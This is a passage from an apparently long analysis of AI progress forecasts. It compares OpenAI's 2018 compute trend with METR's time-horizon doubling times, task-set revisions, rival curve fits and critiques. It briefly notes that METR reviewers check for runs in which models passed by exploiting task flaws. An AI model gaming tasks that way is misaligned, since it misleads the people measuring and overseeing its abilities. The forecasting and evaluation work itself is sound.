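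The prediction that the rate couldn't last was right, but growth slowed long before AI companies ran out of money. Published estimates put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of GPT-3, which came out almost three years later, at $4.6 million. AI companies could have paid for a much larger training run in 2020 but chose not to. Spending has since climbed steeply. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. The limit on spending has risen too, with investment in AI infrastructure alone now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

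Chip supply has been a tighter constraint. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You considers a tenfold increase in capacity every year unrealistic, but thinks a fivefold increase, though ambitious, might be feasible. OpenAI's 2018 trend required slightly more than a tenfold increase each year.

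Even fivefold growth outpaces growth in the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading companies can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once their share is large, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend much more directly on total production.

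Companies can also train for longer on the same chips, and since 2020 they have lengthened frontier runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This can't continue indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. A company that starts a very long run today may end up with a worse model than a competitor that waits and then trains for less time on better hardware. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. So this limit has probably not yet taken effect. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, doubling every six and a half months. Some forecasters expect that this would slow the growth of time horizons too.

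### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had typically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February, and outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. The limits described above don't fully explain this change.

Epoch AI attributes this to a cheaper way of improving models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training follows, and for recent models it includes a lot of practice at solving problems. Until late 2024, companies typically used about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New post-training methods then let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the new methods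 gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had while rivals were ahead in coding.

The comparison covers only final training runs, and a doubling time for those runs leaves out growth in the compute used for experiments. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

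A trend in training compute can also fit the largest models but fail to describe the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant more than 50 times. The largest models kept roughly to the trend, but they were often not the best.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra did use more, at nearly 10²⁷ operations.

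By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The figure includes post-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes.

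McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Epoch AI has to infer many of its figures from prices, speeds and remarks by executives, and it labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, "speculative". OpenAI, by contrast, was able to confirm most of its 2018 estimates with the people who had trained the systems. If the recent estimates are too high, compute has grown more slowly than fivefold a year, and the 2018 curve overestimated its growth by even more.

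## METR's seven-month doubling time for software tasks

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The newest model in that analysis, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. METR's long-run trend has since proved too shallow, whereas OpenAI's 2018 compute curve proved far too steep. METR also found a much faster rate in its most recent data but did not trust it. Extrapolating that rate gave a forecast that was close after one year and too high after two.

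### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's first task set, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. Ninety-seven were software tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each, and 66 were single-step tasks that take a few seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

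To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human times and used researchers' estimates instead.

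Leaving out the failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler finds that counting them raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The professionals were also new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintain it. The AI models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon is therefore best read as an hour of work for a capable newcomer to the code.

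The AI models then attempt the same tasks using a scaffold, which is software that lets a model run commands and see the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR used the same scaffold for most models and ran each model about eight times on each task, which it has since cut to six. METR counts every run as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a graded score it sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the task.

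From these results METR estimates how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, with a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, and *h* and *β* are the two numbers fitted for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and a third of two-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1.

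The curve averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR reports that the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to fit a log-linear trend to the horizons of the record-setting models against the dates their developers announced them. Each horizon is uncertain, typically by a factor of about two either way, but the errors tend to go in the same direction because all the models are tested on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon.

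### One trend, several rates

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings later. A single exponential trend with a doubling time of 207 days runs close to all the models in between.

It was less clear whether growth had recently sped up, and METR's answer changed within a few months. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. In the revised version, it was about 20% faster, with a doubling every 172 days. The revision includes o3, which came out a month after the first version and lies well above the long-run line. If growth had stayed at the old rate, a model would be that far above the line only about six times in a thousand.

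Kwa and colleagues distrusted the even shorter doubling times for the most recent models (143 days, or about three months with the shortest tasks excluded) because they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025. If the long-run trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Despite their doubts, they also projected the recent trend, which gave about a 50% chance that AI would reach that horizon in late 2026 or 2027.

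METR also checked whether the trend was specific to its own tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days. Part of that speed probably comes from errors in the estimates of how long the bugs take humans to fix, which seem to be too low, especially for the easiest bugs. Weak models solve mostly easy bugs, so their horizons came out too short. Stronger models' horizons were less affected, which made the trend too steep. If the estimates had been too low by the same factor for every bug, the doubling time would not have changed.

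A second check used 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the comparison to other kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were growing at similar rates but were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, that gap is a lag of roughly two years. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

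### The trend extended from February 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 346 days later. METR first published a horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 on February 20. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes, and revised the estimate to about 12 hours.

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon and uses each of the three growth rates to project the time horizons of GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The estimates in the last column use METR's second task set, TH1.1, and those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were made before the correction.

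| Model | Days later | 207-day doubling | 172-day doubling | Three-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 164 | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 273 | 2.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 346 | 3.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 14 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |

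The seven-month trend's predictions were too low every time, and by February 2026 they were off by a factor of almost four. The three-month rate's predictions were within about 20% of the measured values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, but 50% too high for Opus 4.5.

That is a good result for an estimate that its own authors distrusted, but weak evidence that short windows are reliable in general. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean a doubling every 144 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the high end a doubling every 57 days. The data rule out the two slower rates, at least between these two models, but do little to show which faster rate is right.

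The result also depends on where the extrapolation starts. Starting from o3, which had a time horizon of two hours in April 2025, the three-month doubling time gives 19 hours for Opus 4.6, well above METR's estimate. The seven-month doubling time gives 5.4 hours, just inside the interval around that estimate.

Someone who decided in early 2025 to trust only the latest year of data could have made any of three forecasts for Opus 4.6. The doubling times for the models of 2024 were three months, 143 days and ryan_greenblatt's 185 days, which give time horizons of 14, 5.4 and 3.7 hours. The last is barely more than the long-run trend gives. In the earlier one-year example, with six models, the line could be wrong by a factor of about six after another year, and a forecast that uncertain will sometimes be close to the truth by luck.

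Confidence in very fast growth had fallen in the middle of the period. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's tasks, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

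### How new tasks changed the slope

GPT-5's horizon is 3.6 hours in the table above, rather than two, because the tasks changed. In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description, the human completion time or both for another 53. Most of the removed and rewritten tasks had been confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

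| Task set and newest model | All models since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, to o3 (April 2025) | 207 days | 172 days | 143 days |
| TH1, to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| TH1.1, to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The first row comes from Kwa and colleagues, whose figure for models since 2023 leaves out the shortest tasks. The other two rows come from METR, which added models for the second row and changed the tasks for the third. For models since 2023, nearly all of the speed-up appears when the tasks change. For models since 2024, the new models and the new tasks each account for roughly half of the speed-up, measured in doublings per year.

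The new tasks changed the slope because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates that changed most were for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and for GPT-5, which rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models were released 640 days apart, so their estimates imply a doubling every 159 days on the old tasks and every 109 days on the new ones.

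METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a small effect. When METR ran the same tasks on both systems, some horizons were higher on the new one and others were lower. METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

The overall doubling time of 196 days is fitted to a mix of old and new estimates, because METR did not retest any model from before 2023 and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those three points are the furthest from the middle of the window, so they strongly influence the slope. The doubling times from the two task sets therefore agree partly because both fits use the same three estimates.

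METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The change may not be only noise, even though the new doubling times lie within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals describe what would happen with an entirely fresh set of tasks, but most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, so a change of this size is more surprising than it would be with a fresh set.

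The change of task set also affects whether the seven-month trend appears to have held. On TH1, extending a 207-day doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 97 minutes for GPT-5 and 140 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR measured 138 and 289 minutes, with intervals that include both forecasts, so it could reasonably write that its 2025 measurements were consistent with the historical trend. On TH1.1, both forecasts fall below the intervals. The TH1.1 result is probably the better one, since METR considers the new task set an improvement, but nobody forecasting in March 2025 could have known that the measure would change.

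The difference has a large effect on forecasts. Over two years, doubling every 165 days produces 21-fold growth, while doubling every 131 days produces 48-fold growth.

### The 16-hour limit

By the start of 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). TH1.1 had more long tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

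A model's 50% horizon is easy to locate when there are plenty of shorter and longer tasks. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond them to find where it crosses 50%, which makes the estimate unstable. For the usual range of steepness, the formula gives a horizon of 19 to 24 hours for a model that succeeds on 70% of eight-hour tasks, and 32 to 48 hours for one that succeeds on 80%. That ten-point difference is about three tasks out of 31, so a few badly written tasks, or a few wrong guesses about how long tasks take people, could double a model's estimated horizon.

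A benchmark reaches its ceiling when it has too few tasks that the best models fail. This is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate, even though the new task set had narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. It is also why a mistake in the regularization mattered. The penalty affects the shape of the curve, and there were few long tasks to offset that effect.

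On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. The limit arrived at an awkward time for anyone testing the trend. At one doubling every four months, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would pass 16 hours before the end of March. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out that year, but in August METR's page still listed both among the models without a published horizon. (METR gives limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps.)

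### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

The same limit affects a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. On January 14, 2026, she forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th percentile at 40 hours.

Seven weeks later, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra did not take the new estimate of 12 hours literally and relied more on the individual results. METR had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Elsewhere, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone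 could measure it.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful at that length. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on everything before it, while a month-long project is usually easy to divide and may go faster with a team. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to keep working on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing it. The horizon could then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead of a single person.

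The March forecast is more than four times the January one, and only one new model and a handful of task results came out between them. January's median stayed close to the long-run trend. March's guess implies a much faster rate, because going from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December takes about three doublings in 329 days, or one every 108 days.

### The November 2026 update

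On November 20, 2026, METR published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The estimates cover public models and the skills that matter most for speeding up AI research. The new task set, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets. Horizons on TH2 double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase per year.

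That is 110 days, between TH1.1's 131 days for models since 2023 and its 89 days for models since 2024. The figure shows that fast growth has lasted, but because TH2 also has different tasks, it is not evidence of a slowdown from 89 days or a speed-up from 131. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong forum post about TH1.1, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of one by November. Some news reports compared the 3.6 months with a doubling every four months on METR's "original" chart. The original doubling time was seven months, and four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023.

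The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models. If we treat this as a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, we can run a second test over a longer period, the 634 days from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the date of the update.

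| Doubling time | Horizon on November 20, 2026 | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 8.4 hours | Too low by a factor of 4.8 |
| 172 days | 13 hours | Too low by a factor of 3.1 |
| Four months | 37 hours | About right |
| Three months | 125 hours | Too high by a factor of 3.1 |

The three-month rate, which had been close in February, was now about as far off as the 172-day rate, in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra came out before the update, so the table slightly overstates the three-month rate's error. But even if the release had been two months earlier, the three-month curve would already have been at 79 hours. A larger uncertainty is that "a working week" loosely describes a measurement on new tasks, and the change from TH1 to TH1.1 showed that new tasks alone can change a model's horizon by half. Even with an error of that size, both the seven-month and three-month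 forecasts would still be wrong.

The four-month row was chosen here after the outcome was known, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast, but it helps explain Cotra's results. In January, Cotra's fast case was a four-month doubling time, which implied 40 hours by the end of the year. That was also the 80th percentile of the forecast. Models reached about that level six weeks before the end of the year, so the median of 24 hours was too low. Cotra's March guess of more than 100 hours looks too high, because at 3.6 months per doubling, 40 hours in late November becomes about 52 hours by the end of December. A much stronger model could still reach 100 hours by then, and the guess was about the kind of tasks in METR's earlier sets, which were less open-ended than some of the new ones.

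METR's long-range forecast from 2025 is holding up less well. A one-month horizon of 167 hours is just over two doublings from 40 hours, which would take until about the end of June 2027 at the current rate. Even if growth immediately slowed back to one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would reach 167 hours in January 2028, before Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval begins. They had warned that the interval left out changes in the growth rate, and the rate seems to have changed.

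All these figures describe tasks with a clear measure of success. Developers train models heavily on such tasks because a program can check millions of attempts at a coding or mathematics problem and reward the successful ones. Choosing a research direction is much harder to train this way, because the result may take months to judge. METR therefore also gave the models work that calls for judgment. In one exercise, the models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

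Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed these exercises and was not surprised by the results. The results are hard to place on the time-horizon chart. Models lagged on the messier tasks of 2025 but were improving at the usual rate, so a forecaster could estimate how long they would take to catch up. When every design fails, there is no rate of improvement to extrapolate, and the models may be one good release or many years away from a useful design.

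## Rival curves and causes for the same time-horizon data

METR calculates its doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons. Several other curves fit the same data equally well but give very different forecasts. Choosing among them depends on how reliable the measurements are and what has been driving the growth.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed the results from METR's second task set, TH1.1, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. Moss treated the AI models as students and METR's tasks as questions. In the model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random amount, because tasks of equal length can be unequally hard.

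Moss then fitted four curves for how ability changes with release date. A linear rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve bends upward, which means faster-than-exponential growth. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fit about equally well, but they predict very different dates for future milestones.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
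|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval holds only if its curve is the right one. A forecaster who can't choose between the linear and quadratic curves has to place the 125-year horizon anywhere from July 2028 to October 2033, a range of more than five years that still leaves out the saturating curve. Moss thinks forecasters have to rely on their prior beliefs to choose a curve, because the data don't settle the choice.

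METR researchers replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the other shapes would probably fit the early years badly. They expected a straight line or a power law with a slight upward bend to fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fit about equally well. None of them fit a visible kink in the data well, because growth seems to have changed pace around the time the TH1.1 data begin.

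Later data haven't settled the question either. Moss's dates imply a month of about 720 hours, counting day and night, rather than the 167 working hours that METR uses. On that basis, the linear curve, which doubles every 4.3 months, predicted a time horizon of about 21 hours for late November 2026. By then, the best models could do tasks of roughly 40 hours, or a working week. This is about twice the forecast and may be a sign of faster growth, but the change to new tasks and the usual variation between models could together explain the gap.

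Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR researchers answered that their curve accounts for those differences because they fit it to the results of all tasks of each length, and Moss withdrew part of the criticism. The disagreement affects forecast dates less than its size suggests. Moss's lenient and strict definitions of 80% success give Claude 3.7 Sonnet horizons of 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, but under the linear curve they put the one-month horizon only 20 months apart, in February 2029 and October 2030.

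### A plateau dated to 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, goes further and argues that progress may soon level off. It fits an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds less to the horizon than the month before, falls on June 6, 2025.

METR had rejected S-curves because it saw no sign of growth slowing. It added that when all the data come from the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can shift the estimated ceiling enormously. METR had also fitted an S-curve in 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future.

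The two S-curve fits disagree largely because they measure error differently. METR measures error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The 2026 paper minimizes squared error in the horizons themselves. A 20% miss is then 1.7 minutes for the GPT-4 version of November 2023 and 28 minutes for GPT-5, and after squaring, the GPT-5 miss counts about 260 times as much. A handful of recent models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 have very little effect on it.

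By that measure, the S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential. Its average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for the exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively. But the S-curve has three parameters and the exponential has two, and METR chose its line to minimize a different kind of error. The comparison also uses the same data the S-curve was fitted to. The paper acknowledges these problems and offers the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast.

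Still, the curve implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The first record-setting model after that point, Grok 4 in July 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be a little under four hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, on the same task set, although the interval around that estimate ran from under two hours to more than 20. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 is more than ten times the ceiling, which is too large a miss for new tasks to explain.

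The paper's more elaborate model multiplies two S-curves. One is for base models and has its inflection point in November 2024. The other is for reasoning (training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers) and has its inflection point in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. But doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon every 207 days gives only about five hours by July 2026, less than half of what METR had measured in February, so the forecast was too low well before the predicted slowdown.

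The idea behind the two-part model has held up better than its dates. If ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, growth continues until the last one levels off. The paper proves this for a set of evenly spaced S-curves and concludes that exponential growth will end unless breakthroughs keep arriving. In that proof, the percentage growth rate falls as each technology matures, because fewer are left to contribute, but in METR's data the rate rises. If this theory is right, new sources of growth must have added more than the maturing technologies lost.

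### How much the slope depends on the measurement

All these curves take METR's horizons as given, but an error that mainly affects the newest models would change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler checked only one part of the measurement, the time each task takes people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. One possible bias remains untested because the public data can't reveal it. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, making the newest models' horizons too short and the fitted growth too slow.

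Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), examined the other main step, the curve that turns a model's successes and failures into a horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The better record shortened the horizon because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures there make the curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks over 30 hours that would pull the far end of the curve back down.

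Barry tried about ten other curves. The reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A simpler version of METR's own curve, with the same steepness for every AI model, gave the most accurate predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

Errors in METR's task lengths probably also inflate the horizons of models near the top of the range. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably those whose lengths METR overestimated most. Correcting for this could lower the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25% to 40%, but it makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5. Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

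The table shows how such changes to Opus 4.6's horizon affect the doubling time over a short and a long period, assuming horizons of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two seconds for GPT-2.

| Method for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 year) | Doubling time since GPT-2 (7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by METR | 12 hours | 97 days | 177 days |
| Same steepness for all models | 8.4 hours | 113 days | 184 days |
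| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 118 days | 185 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days | 187 days |
| Private tasks only, corrected | 5.3 hours | 143 days | 193 days |

The largest change lengthens the seven-year doubling time by 9% and the one-year doubling time by almost half. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust therefore supports the long-run trend much more than it supports a rate calculated from the latest few models. Most of the recent speed-up still remains, because even the longest one-year doubling time, 143 days, is well below METR's original 207 days.

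Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat in the middle of the range, for tasks between two and 30 minutes long. Models from the GPT-4 period have horizons in that stretch, and for some of them Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. A fitting window that starts in 2023 begins with these models, so its slope depends on horizons that are hard to estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these estimates to match METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on these tasks well, even where it measures task length poorly. That is some reassurance about the past trend, but it doesn't help much with extrapolation, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks longer than those in the set.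 Another stretch where difficulty stays flat could make horizons jump without much improvement in the models. Moss's dates for a 125-year horizon assume that no such change occurs.

Redefining the horizon can change the slope far more than any of these corrections. People also fail METR's tasks, and more often as the tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the human professionals. By this definition, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period.

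Much of the gap comes from defining the new horizon as the point where the human and AI success curves cross. When the two curves fall at similar rates, a small rise in one moves the crossing point a long way, and if the AI curve is above the human curve everywhere, the horizon is infinite. The doubling time of 1.9 months therefore describes how quickly models are approaching human reliability on these tasks, and it is doubtful that the trend can be extended as an exponential.

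### Objections to the tasks themselves

Some critics think METR's tasks can't support any trend. The forum user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that estimates for the leading models of that year relied on just 14 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. If its true horizon was closer to two hours, the doubling time between it and Opus 4.6 would be about 134 days instead of 97.

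A second objection is that companies could train on the tasks METR has made public, which are about 15% of the set and include all five machine-learning research problems in TH1.1. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. The drop came almost entirely from removing the research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar problems elsewhere. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

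The tasks are also tidier than most real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task scores 3.2 out of 16 on METR's 16 measures of messiness, and none scores above eight. METR reports that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, writes in a note for METR (2026) that companies can use any automatically scored task for training. To avoid overestimating what models can do in practice, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

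Unrealistic tasks make the horizons too long, but they distort the doubling time only if the gap between the tasks and real work changes. Kwa's point about training suggests it might. If companies train on more and more tasks like METR's, scores could rise faster than usefulness, and the trend would be too steep. METR found that models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, which is evidence against this, but the finding is from 2025, and even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

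METR has also defended the trend with data sets from other kinds of work, which are noisy individually but together show similar growth. A critic replied in Transformer that these data sets share the faults of METR's own: annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies tune their models for them. If so, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of data sets suggests.

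Kwa concedes many of these limits but still defends the long-run slope. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on a doubling time fitted to the whole range. Such an error could affect the recent slope more. Kwa reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025, because it has no human timings for most of its longest tasks and its guesses for those may be consistently too high or too low.

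### Does horizon growth follow compute?

It could be easier to choose between the curves if we knew what causes the growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) attributes it to compute, deriving that the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to the growth rate of compute.

A simplified version of the derivation has two steps. First, suppose that the horizon *H* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms *A*, raised to some power *a*. In terms of percentage growth rates,

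growth of H = a · (growth of A + growth of C)

This alone would let better algorithms make up for slower compute growth. The second step removes that possibility. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, experiments take compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last:

growth of A = k · C^λ / A^φ

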